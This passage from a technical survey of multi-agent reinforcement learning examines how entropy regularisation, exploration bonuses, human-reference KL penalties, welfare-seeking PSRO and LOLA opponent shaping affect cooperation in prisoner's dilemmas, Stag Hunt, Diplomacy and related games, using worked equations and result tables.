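where V is the average value of the state, and time runs in units that absorb the learning rate. The critic estimates rewards only, so Q and V leave out any entropy the agent will collect later. With two actions, subtracting the equation for defection from the equation for cooperation cancels V and H. Write ℓ for the log-odds of cooperating, log(p/(1 − p)), and A for the advantage of cooperating, which is its value minus the value of defecting. Then

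dℓ/dt = A − τℓ.

Without entropy regularisation, the log-odds are the sum of all past advantages, so an early advantage counts as much as a recent one. Regularisation reduces the weight of an advantage from t units of time ago to e^(−τt) of its original value, so old preferences fade over a time of about 1/τ.

Suppose that defecting is better than cooperating by 1 for 100 units of time, and that cooperating is better by 1 after that. An agent without entropy regularisation that starts at even odds reaches log-odds of −100 for cooperating. It needs another 100 units to return to even odds, and for nearly all of that time it almost never cooperates. With τ = 0.5, the log-odds level off at −2, a cooperation probability of 0.12, and the agent returns to even odds about 1.4 units after the switch.

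The damping term was already known from simpler games. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, derived the same equation for Q-learners that choose actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/τ) in a single-round game. They found that such a game can have up to three resting points at low exploration rates, but only one above a critical rate, and that learners then reach it from every starting policy. Entropy can remove defection in this way, but whether the remaining point is cooperative depends on the game.

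### Why learners settle down

Some learners never reach an equilibrium without entropy regularisation. Geng, Barfuss and colleagues show this with a version of Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Their version has two states with opposite winning rules, and one player can switch between them. When the agents ignored the future, their policies moved in closed loops. At a discount factor of 0.95, the policies became chaotic, and changing the starting point by one thousandth eventually led to a different path.

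Such learners do not settle because their learning conserves a weighted volume. If a cloud of starting policies all learn at once without entropy regularisation, the cloud moves and changes shape, but its volume, suitably weighted, stays the same. In a single-round game, this is the ordinary volume measured in log-odds. In games with several states, the weight also depends on the discount factor and on how the agents' actions change the state. A cloud of constant volume cannot shrink to a point, so unregularised learners cannot all converge on a policy that mixes actions. They can only converge on deterministic policies, where the log-odds are infinite.

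Geng, Barfuss and colleagues prove that, for N agents, K states and M actions, the entropy term contributes NK(M − 1)τ to the rate at which the cloud's volume contracts in logarithmic coordinates. With two agents, two states and two actions at τ = 1, this contribution is 4, so the term by itself would cut the volume to about a fiftieth in one unit of time. In the Matching Pennies experiment, the entropy term led all the agents to choose each action half the time. The paper describes this as fair cooperation, but the two rewards add up to 1 in every round whatever the players do, so the agents could achieve fairness but not a higher total reward.

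Shrinking volume does not guarantee convergence, since a cloud can collapse onto a loop. Kianercy and Galstyan could rule this out for two agents with one probability each, because loops cannot form in two dimensions when area always shrinks. In larger games, each equilibrium needs its own test. Near an equilibrium, a small change in the log-odds changes the advantages, which then change the log-odds. If J is the matrix of these responses, small deviations grow or decay according to J − τI. The equilibrium is stable when τ exceeds the real part of every eigenvalue of J, meaning that old preferences fade faster than the agents' reactions to one another can amplify them.

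Sun and colleagues give a convergence guarantee for any single-round game, with any number of players. Their agents use natural policy gradient, a variant of the policy-gradient method that corrects for how a policy's parameters translate into probabilities. Each update multiplies the old log-odds by 1 − ητ, where η is the step size, and then adds η times the current advantage, so preferences fade here too. The distance from equilibrium is the most that any agent could still gain in reward plus entropy by changing its policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, τ is more than twice the total number of actions of all players, and the step size is small enough, an upper bound on this distance shrinks by a constant factor at every step, which is called linear convergence.

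The guarantee requires regularisation so strong that agents choose almost at random, so it has little bearing on cooperation. With two players and two actions each, τ must be above 8. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, defecting is better by 1/3, but at τ = 8 the agents still cooperate 49% of the time. In any two-action game with payoffs in that range, the probabilities of the two actions at τ = 8 can be no further apart than 53% and 47%.

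Much weaker regularisation was enough in practice. Sun and colleagues generated random games for three agents with three, four and five actions, for which the theorem requires τ above 24. Learning failed to converge with little or no regularisation, but converged linearly with τ at about 0.1. At that strength, an action worth 0.5 more than another is about 150 times as likely, so the agents still respond strongly to reward. A larger τ sped up convergence but made the resulting policies more random. The same pattern appeared in random games with five states, which the theorem does not cover. These experiments measured convergence, and random games have no particular cooperative outcome for agents to converge to.

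### A dilemma with environmental feedback

The best evidence that entropy can lead learners to cooperate comes from a game in the revised paper by Geng, Barfuss and colleagues. Two agents play a donation game in a prosperous state, where cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 5. If either defects, the environment moves to a degraded state where neither earns anything. It recovers with probability 0.05 per round, so a collapse lasts 20 rounds on average. The discount factor is 0.9.

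The equilibria can be worked out by hand if both agents cooperate with the same probability x. Let V be the value of being in the prosperous state. The degraded state is worth 0.31V, because all it offers is a chance of recovery later. In the prosperous state, each agent earns 4x on average in the current round, and both cooperate with probability x², which keeps the state prosperous. Therefore

V = 4x + 0.9(x²V + (1 − x²)0.31V),

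which gives V = 4x/(0.7207 − 0.6207x²). Cooperating costs an agent 1 at once. If the co-player also cooperates, it prevents a collapse, which is worth 0.9(V − 0.31V), or 0.62V. The advantage of cooperating is therefore

A = −1 + 0.62xV.

It is −1 when x is 0 and about 23.8 when x is 1, and it changes sign at about 0.48. The same threshold applies when the two agents behave differently, so an agent does better by cooperating whenever its co-player cooperates more than about 48% of the time.

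At a quantal response equilibrium, A equals τ times the log-odds of x. Solving this for four strengths gives:

| Exploration strength τ | Stable values of x | Unstable value between them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 and almost 1 | 0.47 |
| 1.5 | Almost 1 | None |
| 3 | 0.52 and almost 1 | 0.82 |
| 5.5 | 0.51 | None |

At τ = 0.5, agents that start below x = 0.47 end up mostly defecting, and those that start above it end up cooperating. Geng, Barfuss and colleagues found that each outcome attracts about half of the policy space, which also includes starting points where the two agents differ. A value of x is stable only if the response of the advantage to the log-odds is below τ. The response is about 0.11 at x = 0.13, so that value is stable, but 1.23 at x = 0.47, so that one is not.

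At τ = 1.5, all starting points led to cooperation, because an agent loses much less by leaving mutual defection than by leaving mutual cooperation. When both defect, an agent that cooperates loses only 1, so a modest reward for randomness is enough to bring it back towards even odds. Once the probability of cooperation passes 48%, cooperating earns more even without the entropy reward, and each agent's cooperation makes cooperating more attractive to the other. When both cooperate, an agent that defects loses 23.8. An entropy reward strong enough to remove the defecting outcome therefore still leaves a cooperating agent with only roughly a one in eight million chance of defecting in any round.

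More entropy is harmful. At τ = 5.5, both agents choose almost at random, and the environment is prosperous in only about 6% of rounds, compared with 5% in the defecting outcome at τ = 0.5. Nearly random agents do almost as badly as defectors because one defection is enough to cause a collapse. For agents with equal probabilities, cooperation is the only stable outcome when τ is between about 0.9 and 1.95. Above that range, a nearly random outcome is also stable, and above about 4.7 it is the only stable outcome. A researcher who did not know the payoffs in advance could easily choose a value outside the useful range.

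### Entropy in a spatial public goods game

In *MAPPO-LCR*, Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) varied the entropy weight in a much larger population. They placed 40,000 agents on a grid, each belonging to five overlapping groups of five. A cooperator contributes 1 unit to each of its groups. The game multiplies the contributions to a group by a factor r and divides the result equally among its members. The agents shared one policy network, trained with a critic that observed the whole grid. At the start, cooperators filled one half of the grid and defectors filled the other.

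Yang and colleagues tested six entropy weights from 0 to 0.5. At returns below r = 5, cooperation appeared once the weight exceeded 0.01, and larger weights produced it at lower returns. Above r = 5, a high weight slowed the approach to full cooperation because agents kept trying defection after cooperation had become the better choice. They attribute the cooperation below r = 5 to random early moves, which help agents escape defection by giving the critic more examples of cooperation to learn from.

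A simpler explanation is that some of the cooperation at low returns could be noise that disappears without the entropy term. An agent that switches from defecting to cooperating gets back r/5 of each unit it contributes, so its total payoff in the current round changes by r − 5. When r is below 5, it loses by cooperating, as in the single-round prisoner's dilemma. If we ignore later rounds, the quantal response formula predicts 27% cooperation at r = 4.5 with an entropy weight of 0.5, even if the agents have learned nothing about the benefits of cooperating. With a weight of 0.1, it predicts less than 1%. These figures are only a rough guide, since this kind of software often rescales advantages during training.

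Above r = 5, agents get back more than they put in from their own contributions, so the dilemma disappears. Yang and colleagues used a small entropy weight of 0.001 in their main experiments, and all 50 runs ended in full defection below 5 and full cooperation above it. Entropy at that level did not change which action the agents learned. The ablation supports the claim that a high weight slows learning when cooperation is already best, but it is weak evidence that entropy solves the dilemma.

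### When random play favours defection

In the game with environmental feedback, entropy regularisation works because random play is just above the threshold for cooperation. If both agents choose at random, each cooperates 50% of the time, and cooperation is more rewarding when that rate is above 48%. For a benefit of b, the threshold is √(1.16/b). This is below one half only when b is greater than about 4.6, so the experiment's benefit of 5 is barely large enough.

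With b = 2, as in the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the threshold is 0.76. Mutual cooperation is still stable without entropy, but random play now favours defection. A mostly defecting equilibrium exists at every exploration strength, while a strong entropy term (τ above about 1) eliminates the cooperative one.

Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, describe the same danger in the Stag Hunt. In their version, a shared stag is worth 3 and a failed stag hunt 0, while a hare is worth 2 to a lone hare hunter and 1.5 when both hunt hare. Hunting stag is better only if the co-player does so more than 60% of the time, so hare is the better reply to a co-player who chooses at random. When the two agents started near the stag outcome, raised their exploration and then lowered it again, they moved to hare and stayed there. Enough exploration by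 just one agent has the same effect. Leonardos and Piliouras also prove that exploration can increase the agents' rewards by an arbitrarily large factor in some games and reduce them by an arbitrarily large factor in others.

In the first version of their paper, Geng, Barfuss and colleagues added entropy to the earlier game with a rich and a poor state, where the rich state returns when both agents cooperate. Without entropy, learning can lead to three stable outcomes: agents defect in both states (always-defect), cooperate in both (always-cooperate), or cooperate only in the rich state. The last resembles grim trigger because both agents go on defecting after a single defection. Always-defect is stable at any discount factor. With a moderate amount of entropy, agents reached a mostly cooperative policy from every starting point. With too much, they played at random.

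This result also depends on the payoffs. With benefits of b₁ in the rich state and b₂ in the poor one, always-cooperate is stable, as before, when γ(b₁ − b₂) exceeds c. But if both agents cooperate with probability x in both states, the rich state is worth (b₁ − b₂)x more than the poor one, and cooperating has an advantage of −c + γ(b₁ − b₂)x². At x = 1/2, this advantage is positive only if γ(b₁ − b₂) exceeds 4c. Otherwise, an equilibrium with less than 50% cooperation exists at every exploration strength. Entropy can therefore remove defection only when the reward for restoring the environment is at least four times what is needed to keep cooperation stable.

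If the two benefits are equal, the states only record whether both agents cooperated in the previous round. The game is then an ordinary IPD with a simplified memory, and entropy cannot remove defection. The same holds for full memory-one policies. If a co-player cooperates with the same probability after every outcome, it does not reciprocate, so cooperating always lowers the agent's payoff by c, and the agent's log-odds of cooperating settle at −c/τ after every outcome. Two agents that play this way are in a quantal response equilibrium at every exploration strength, however large the benefit. Linearising the learning equation shows that this equilibrium is also stable. A moderate exploration strength might still enlarge the basin of a cooperative equilibrium, but some starting policies will always lead to defection.

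These games differ in where the punishment for defecting comes from. In the game with environmental feedback, defecting damages the environment even if the co-player chooses at random. In the IPD, the only punishment is the co-player's response, and a more random co-player responds less to defection.

Other forms of exploration weaken reciprocity in the same way. In the IPD, Barfuss and Meylahn found that always-defect was stable for their learners at every value of ε, the fixed probability of choosing at random. Win-stay, lose-shift was stable only with a discount factor above 0.5 when exploration was rare and above 0.73 at ε = 0.2. Above about ε = 0.33, it was not stable at any discount factor. The payoffs were 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1.5 for a lone defector and −0.2 for a lone cooperator. An entropy-regularised agent explores less when one action is much better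 than the other, so unlike an agent with a fixed ε, it can keep a strongly preferred pattern nearly intact. These thresholds therefore do not apply directly to entropy-regularised agents, but they show that exploration can destroy the reciprocity that cooperation depends on.

Cooperation need not peak at intermediate exploration rates either. *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation among Q-learners in a spatial prisoner's dilemma was most vulnerable at those rates. Those agents adjusted how much they explored according to differences in reputation between neighbours, so the finding concerns a different mechanism, but it is still a reason not to treat moderate randomness as a safe default.

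### Single moves and long sequences

In all the games where researchers have traced the effect of entropy in detail, a single random move can be an act of cooperation, but in Cleanup cooperating takes a long series of moves. Geng, Barfuss and colleagues acknowledge that randomness in single actions may not produce coherent sequences of cooperative behaviour.

An agent that chooses among four moves at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of making a particular sequence of ten. Many routes may lead to the river, which improves the odds, but random movement also tends to bring the agent back to where it started. Increasing the entropy weight does not help once the moves are random, and it makes a useful sequence harder to carry out after the agent has found it. Bonuses for reaching unfamiliar states address this problem more directly, because they reward the agent for where its moves take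 it.

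## The case for exploration bonuses

An exploration bonus rewards an agent for reaching states or trying behaviour that would otherwise be rare. Researchers often withdraw the bonus during training, so much of the case for it depends on whether a temporary reward can permanently change the behaviour agents eventually learn.

### Entropy over states

An agent's occupancy measure gives the discounted share of time that it spends in state s taking action a:

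μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a),

where the sum runs over all steps t. The values add up to 1. The entropy of μ is the entropy of the states visited plus the average entropy of the agent's moves in those states.

An agent that walks round a circuit of ten squares, spending equal time on each, has no entropy over its moves but an occupancy entropy of log 10, or about 2.3. An agent that stays on one square and picks at random among four useless moves has an entropy of log 4, or about 1.4, on both measures. The walking agent therefore gets the larger bonus if the bonus is for occupancy entropy, but the smaller one if it is for random moves.

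*Convex Markov Games* (Gemp, Haupt et al., 2025) defines a class of games that allows such bonuses. In an ordinary Markov game, an agent's expected reward is a sum of fixed rewards weighted by the occupancy measure μ. In a convex Markov game, it can be any continuous function that is concave in the agent's own occupancy measure, such as the usual reward plus τH(μ). The value of visiting a state then depends on how often the agent goes there overall. The paper proves that these games always have a Nash equilibrium in which each agent uses a single, possibly random policy.

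### How a temporary term can have a lasting effect

Entropy regularisation pulls a policy towards the uniform one, where every action is equally likely. The same method can pull it towards any other policy ρ, called the reference. The agent maximises its reward minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far its policy π departs from the reference:

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/ρ(a)).

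With a uniform reference, this equals a constant minus the entropy, so an entropy bonus is a special case. In a single-round game with two actions, the agent's log-odds of cooperating are the reference's log-odds plus A/λ, where A is again the advantage of cooperating.

Suppose two agents start with a large λ, which keeps them close to the reference, and stay in equilibrium as λ gradually falls. The table gives their probability of cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma and in the Stag Hunt where a hare is worth 3 and a shared stag is worth 4.

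| Weight λ | Stag Hunt, reference 50% | Stag Hunt, reference 90% | Prisoner's dilemma, reference 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | Almost 0 | Almost 1 | Almost 0 |

The 90% reference puts both agents above the 75% threshold for hunting stag, so each already has an incentive to hunt stag when the penalty fades. The same reference has no lasting effect in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting always earns more and a temporary term can only select among existing equilibria.

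Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, tested this kind of selection in five small zero-sum games, each with a continuous range of equilibria. Leal set the reference policy at a chosen equilibrium and periodically reset it to the agents' current policy. The agents reached the chosen equilibrium with an average error of 0.007 on a scale no longer than 1. Their exploitability, the total the players could gain by deviating, had a median of 0.00005. When the starting policy and the reference pointed to different equilibria, the agents reached the one the reference pointed to.

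With a fixed reference that was not an equilibrium, exploitability remained at 0.08 to 0.25. The experiments provide no evidence about welfare, because all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the players the same payoffs. In a mixed-motive game, the equilibria may also be far apart, each with its own basin of attraction.

### Annealing the occupancy bonus

To look for equilibria in the IPD, Gemp and colleagues gave both players a bonus on occupancy entropy and then reduced it in steps, which is called annealing. The state was the previous joint action, and γ was 0.99. Their algorithm works as follows:

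1. Both policies start out uniform, with the bonus weight τ at 1.
2. For each player, the algorithm calculates how reward plus bonus would change with the player's occupancy measure, counting only changes that are possible given the other's policy. The squared size of this gradient, summed over players, is the loss.
3. The algorithm adjusts both policies together to reduce the loss.
4. Every 1,000 steps it divides τ by ten, down to a minimum of 0.01, and continues from the policies it has reached. The IPD run took 8,000 steps.

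The loss bounds exploitability, defined here as the most any one player could gain by deviating. That gain is at most τ times the logarithm of the number of state-action pairs, plus a term that shrinks with the loss. With eight pairs and τ = 0.01, the first term is about 0.02. The algorithm imitates methods that trace an equilibrium continuously as τ falls, but it is not guaranteed to converge.

The experiment used the standard prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs rescaled to 0.67 for mutual cooperation, 0.33 for mutual defection, 1 for lone defection and 0 for lone cooperation. The agents learned to reciprocate and earned 0.47 per round, with exploitability close to zero. Two alternatives ended in mutual defection. In one, players took turns following their own gradients, and the other was an existing program that traces equilibria as entropy over moves decreases.

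In a public goods game, three players each decided whether to put their savings into a pool, which grew by 30% and was then split equally. The agents mostly contributed after the others had. If each player's savings are counted as 1, they earned 0.03 each, compared with 0 if nobody contributes and 0.3 if everybody does.

The bonus did not always select the better equilibrium. In the El Farol bar game, each of three players earns 2 at the bar if at most two go, 0 if all three go, and 1 at home. With the bonus, each player went to the bar 71% of the time and earned 1 on average. Without it, players that took turns following their own gradients found an arrangement where one went every night and the other two alternated. Their average rewards were 2, 1.5 and 1.5, which were less equal than with the bonus but higher for every player.

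The method was less exact on a larger task, where two agents had to pass through a narrow doorway to reach a joint goal. Each agent earned a reward of 24.5, and the exploitability was 1.7, about 7% of that reward.

### Why the bonus may not explain the cooperation

The occupancy bonus does not remove the defecting equilibrium from the IPD. If the co-player ignores history, each of the agent's moves affects its occupancy entropy twice, first as an action and then as part of the next state. Apart from a small effect of the opening state, the agent's best policy also ignores history, and its log-odds of cooperating are −c/(2τ), where c is the cost of cooperating, compared with −c/τ for entropy over moves. Two agents can therefore be in a mostly defecting equilibrium at every bonus weight.

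The loss function may explain why the algorithm reached a different outcome. The loss is high when player 1 has an incentive to defect, and the algorithm can reduce it by making player 2 reciprocate more. A selfish learner would change its own policy only to raise its own reward. Gemp and colleagues compared their method only with other complete algorithms, so their results do not separate the effect of the bonus from that of the loss.

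They also annealed a KL penalty that pulled the agents' occupancy measures towards those of people who had played the IPD in an experiment. The table compares the human policy with the two learned policies.

| Policy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned with entropy bonus | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Learned with human reference | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
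| Human players | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.46 |

The four probabilities in the first row follow a simple pattern. The chance of cooperating is 0.19, plus 0.07 if the player itself cooperated last time, plus 0.47 if the co-player did. One cooperative move therefore raises the co-player's chance of cooperating by 0.47 in the next round and by 0.07 times as much in the round after, with ever smaller effects later. The discounted total is

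0.47γ/(1 − 0.07γ),

which is 0.50 at γ = 0.99. The co-player's cooperation is worth twice what cooperating costs, so the agent breaks even.

Always cooperating and always defecting both earn about 0.47 against this policy. If one agent switches to always defecting, its own reward barely changes, while its co-player's falls from 0.47 to about 0.27. Exploitability is low because an agent can't gain by deviating, but it doesn't lose anything either. Nearly the same is true of the policy learned with the human reference.

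Against the human policy, always cooperating earns about 0.51 and always defecting about 0.44. Gemp and colleagues report an exploitability of 0.47 for the human policy and 0.00014 for the policy learned from it, but the published probabilities imply that the best reply to the human policy, always cooperating, gains only about 0.05 per round. In this case the less exploitable policy gives a selfish co-player less reason to cooperate.

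### Human references in Diplomacy

Researchers made the most ambitious use of human references in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory but need one another's support to advance. In the "no-press" version, players can communicate only through their moves. An earlier agent, DORA, learned from scratch through self-play. It was superhuman in a two-player version but did poorly with unfamiliar players in the full game, which relies on shared conventions.

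*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) introduced piKL, which searches for good moves while penalising departures from a policy trained to imitate people. With a moderate penalty, it predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation policy and scored much higher. With a weaker penalty, it still played better and more like a human than search without a penalty.

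Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, extended this to self-play training. Their agent, Diplodocus, plans as if the players have different penalty weights, so that some stay closer to human play than others. After the first turn, it chooses its own moves with a very low weight, so it mostly maximises its own score while planning for human-like play from others.

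Bakhtin and colleagues ran 200 games with 62 human participants, each game with one agent and six people. An average player would score about 14%. The two versions of Diplodocus scored 27% and 26%, DORA scored 13%, and an agent trained as a best reply to the imitation policy scored 23%. The standard errors for both versions of Diplodocus and the best-reply agent were about 4 percentage points, so the tournament did not clearly separate Diplodocus from the best-reply agent. Three expert players judged the agents without knowing which was which, and each said they would most like to cooperate with a version of Diplodocus.

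Starting from human play was not enough for DORA to match Diplodocus. In a separate test against other agents, a version of DORA that started from the imitation policy scored 15%, compared with 13% for DORA itself and 28% to 29% for Diplodocus. Without a continuing penalty for departing from human play, both DORA versions moved away from it during training. Diplodocus kept its human reference throughout training and play, so its success is not evidence that a temporary reference has lasting effects.

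Cicero, a later agent that also negotiates in text, combined human data with a search method from the same family. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen games between Cicero and people. Cicero consistently outplayed them through strategy, but its ability to persuade and deceive was limited. *DipLLM* (2025) later compared a fine-tuned language model's moves with the equilibrium policy that piKL produces.

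### Searching for equilibria with high welfare

Human play is only one possible guide. A researcher can also direct exploration towards behaviour that benefits all the players, as several methods do within Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO). PSRO tackles a game with too many policies to list by building up a small set of them:

1. Each player starts with a few policies. The program simulates every combination and records the average rewards in a payoff table.
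2. A solver picks a target from this table, such as a Nash equilibrium among the policies found so far.
3. For each player, reinforcement learning trains a new policy to do as well as possible against the others' part of the target.
4. The program adds the new policies to the set, updates the table and repeats.

This search can overlook good outcomes. *Generalized Response Objectives for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wang and Wellman, 2024) illustrates this with the Traveler's Dilemma, where two players each name a number from 1 to 5. If both name 5, each gets 6, but if one names 4 instead, that player gets 7 and the other gets 3. Starting from 5, the search adds 4, then 3, 2 and 1, and ends with both players naming 1 and getting 2 each.

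Wang and Wellman changed the objective used to train each new policy. One objective was α times the player's own payoff plus (1 − α) times the other player's. Another combined the player's own payoff with the product of both players' payoffs. They tested both objectives in bargaining games, where players with private valuations take turns proposing how to divide a set of items. Both led to equilibria with significantly higher total payoffs than standard PSRO, whichever solver they used. The weighted sum worked best at α = 0.8, with most of the weight on the player's own payoff.

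Nguyen, Gu and Wellman (2025), in *Explicit Exploration for High-Welfare Equilibria in Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, add an exploration policy to the loop. In each round of the search, they train this policy to imitate behaviour that produced high total rewards. They then train the new response against the current target as usual, but penalise it for departing from the exploration policy. The exploration policy changes as the search finds better behaviour, and it requires no additional simulation.

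In a bargaining game and a social dilemma, this method tended to find equilibria with higher welfare than standard PSRO did. But the penalty keeps responses close to high-welfare behaviour, so they may miss a more profitable deviation. The solver can then return an equilibrium that holds among the policies found so far but would break if a new selfish policy were trained. A fair comparison therefore needs to measure both total reward and regret, the amount a player could still gain by deviating in the full game.

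A solver can also favour welfare directly, with a similar risk. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that solvers based on total welfare or bargaining theory achieved significantly higher welfare than most others in Sheriff, a mixed-motive game. But many of the solvers tested do not guarantee even an approximate equilibrium among the policies in the table. *Learning Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (2021) notes that steering learners to high-welfare correlated equilibria, where players may coordinate through shared signals, is NP-hard in general, so researchers cannot expect an efficient method that works in every game.

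### Curiosity bonuses

A curiosity bonus needs no information about welfare or human play. The agent learns to predict what it will observe next, and its prediction error becomes an additional reward. The bonus shrinks as the agent's predictions improve.

*Curiosity-Driven Multi-Agent Exploration with Mixed Objectives* (2022) rewards each agent for errors in predicting both its own next observation and the whole group's. This bonus improved standard learning algorithms in two navigation tasks, but the agents shared a goal and had no reason to exploit one another.

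Few studies test curiosity in social dilemmas, and this can be easy to miss because "intrinsic motivation" doesn't always mean curiosity. Du and colleagues use the term for rewards based on other agents' payoffs, such as altruistic rewards. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (2024) found that intrinsic rewards increased cooperation in some public goods games, but this result is not evidence about rewarding novelty.

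In Cleanup, curiosity could plausibly help agents discover that cleaning makes apples grow. It would not give them a reason to keep cleaning while others do the work, and the bonus would disappear once the river became familiar. Curiosity might also reward an agent for provoking a co-player whose reactions are hard to predict. Without direct tests, the case for curiosity in social dilemmas rests mainly on its success in helping agents explore in other tasks.

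### Who sets the bonus, and what survives it

In most of this work, a designer sets the bonus. The algorithm of Gemp and colleagues controls every player's policy and requires knowledge of the game's rules. Nguyen and colleagues present their method as a way to design strategies and systems that take everyone's welfare into account. The same methods can serve other aims. One objective Wang and Wellman tested rewards a player for lowering the other's payoff. Nguyen and Wellman (2026), in *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, favour equilibria better supported by a fixed dataset, using a term that fades to zero.

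Whether a selfish agent would keep this penalty term depends on the game. In the Stag Hunt example, with a 90% reference and λ = 10, an agent that dropped the penalty would hunt stag every time, because its co-player already does so 91% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma with the same settings, each agent cooperates 89% of the time and earns −1.11. If only one agent dropped the penalty, it would earn −0.22 and the other would earn −2.89. If both dropped it, each would earn −2. The choice of whether to keep the penalty is therefore itself a prisoner's dilemma, so the agents need a designer or an enforceable agreement to keep it in place.

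After the bonus is removed, the outcome is more likely to last if an agent loses reward by deviating. Mutual stag hunting meets this condition and remains stable under small changes in the co-player's behaviour. In the IPD policies that Gemp and colleagues found, each agent is almost indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so the policies do not meet the condition and also fail the stability criterion of Geng, Chen and colleagues. A small bonus of 0.01 remained at the end of the IPD run, so the experiment did not test whether selfish learners would keep cooperating without it.

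Designers can look for joint policies from which no player gains much by deviating. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) maximises total welfare while limiting each player's regret separately, because a low average can hide one player's strong reason to deviate. *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare* (2022) lists candidate joint policies in order of welfare, then checks whether threats of punishment can make each one an approximate equilibrium. In the IPD, mutual cooperation backed by the threat in grim trigger passes this check when γ is at least 1/2. The agents' own policies then give them a reason to cooperate, even without the exploration bonus that helped to find those policies.

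## The case for modelling how others learn

Entropy terms and exploration bonuses change which policies an agent tries, but the agent still treats its co-player's policy as fixed when it updates its own. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2017, drops that assumption. A LOLA agent predicts its co-player's next learning step and accounts for how its own policy affects that step. Later methods share this aim but differ in how they predict the co-player's behaviour and what they need to know about the co-player.

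### The look-ahead objective

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the agent and its co-player, and V₁ and V₂ their expected total rewards. A naive learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

which is its reward after the co-player has taken one more learning step. It assumes that the co-player is a naive learner with step size η, so that

Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂.

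If the step is small, a first-order expansion gives

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂.

The added part is the co-player's step multiplied by the effect of that step on the agent's reward. Both factors depend on θ₁, so differentiating the product gives two terms. Foerster and colleagues kept the one that comes from the agent's influence on the step and dropped the other. A LOLA agent therefore moves θ₁ in the direction

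∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · ∂V₁/∂θ₂ · ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂.

The first part is the naive gradient and the rest is the shaping term. The shaping term is the product of η and two factors: how much a change in the co-player's policy would raise the agent's reward, and how much a change in the agent's policy would alter the co-player's gradient. With several parameters per player, the two factors become a vector and a matrix.

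In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the second factor is zero. If the agent cooperates with probability p and the co-player with probability q, the co-player's reward is

V₂ = −2 − q + 2p.

The slope of V₂ with respect to q is −1 whatever p is, so the agent cannot make the co-player's next step more cooperative. The shaping term is therefore zero, and a LOLA agent learns to defect, as a naive learner does.

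In the repeated game, the co-player's best change depends on how the agent responds. Suppose the co-player cooperates with probability q in every round, and the agent cooperates with probability x after the co-player has cooperated and y after it has defected. If rewards are discounted averages per round, the slope of the co-player's reward with respect to q is

−1 + 2γ(x − y).

This is the value of a cooperative move from the analysis of naive learners, with x − y as the degree of reciprocity. The agent can now make cooperation more attractive to the co-player by raising x or lowering y. When all three probabilities are 1/2, the LOLA direction is

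−γ/2 + 4γη for x, and −γ/2 − 4γη for y.

The naive part, −γ/2, lowers both probabilities, because cooperating reduces the agent's payoff whatever the co-player did before. The shaping term raises x and lowers y. If η is above 1/8, x rises and y falls, so the agent moves towards tit-for-tat. If η is smaller, both probabilities fall, but y falls faster.

### What LOLA agents learned

Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of LOLA agents in the IPD 50 times. With exact gradients, the agents' play matched tit-for-tat in 81% of cases and they averaged −1.06 per step, compared with 20.8% and −1.98 for naive learners. When LOLA agents had to estimate their gradients from sampled games, the figures were 66.4% and −1.17. In a tournament against four older learning algorithms, LOLA had the highest average reward in the IPD but ranked in the middle in repeated Matching Pennies.

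In the Coin Game, the agents used recurrent neural networks and sampled gradients. When LOLA agents had direct access to each other's parameters, about 80% of the coins they collected were their own colour, while naive learners collected coins regardless of colour. When LOLA agents had to estimate the parameters from the co-player's moves, the share fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% of an agent that ignores colour. Many different settings of a network's weights produce the same behaviour, so an agent cannot recover the true parameters from moves alone and predicts the co-player's next learning step less accurately.

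### Does anticipation lead to an arms race?

If LOLA pays against a naive learner, an agent might do better still by anticipating a LOLA learner. Foerster and colleagues called this second-order LOLA and tested it in the IPD with exact gradients. The row agent's reward comes first in each cell:

| | Naive | LOLA | Second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
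| **LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

A naive learner gains by switching to LOLA against each of the three co-players. Switching from LOLA to the second-order version brings no further gain. Against a LOLA agent, it lowers the agent's reward from −1.04 to −1.17, even though the second-order agent now predicts its co-player's learning rule correctly. Against a naive learner, it lowers the reward from −1.28 to −1.46.

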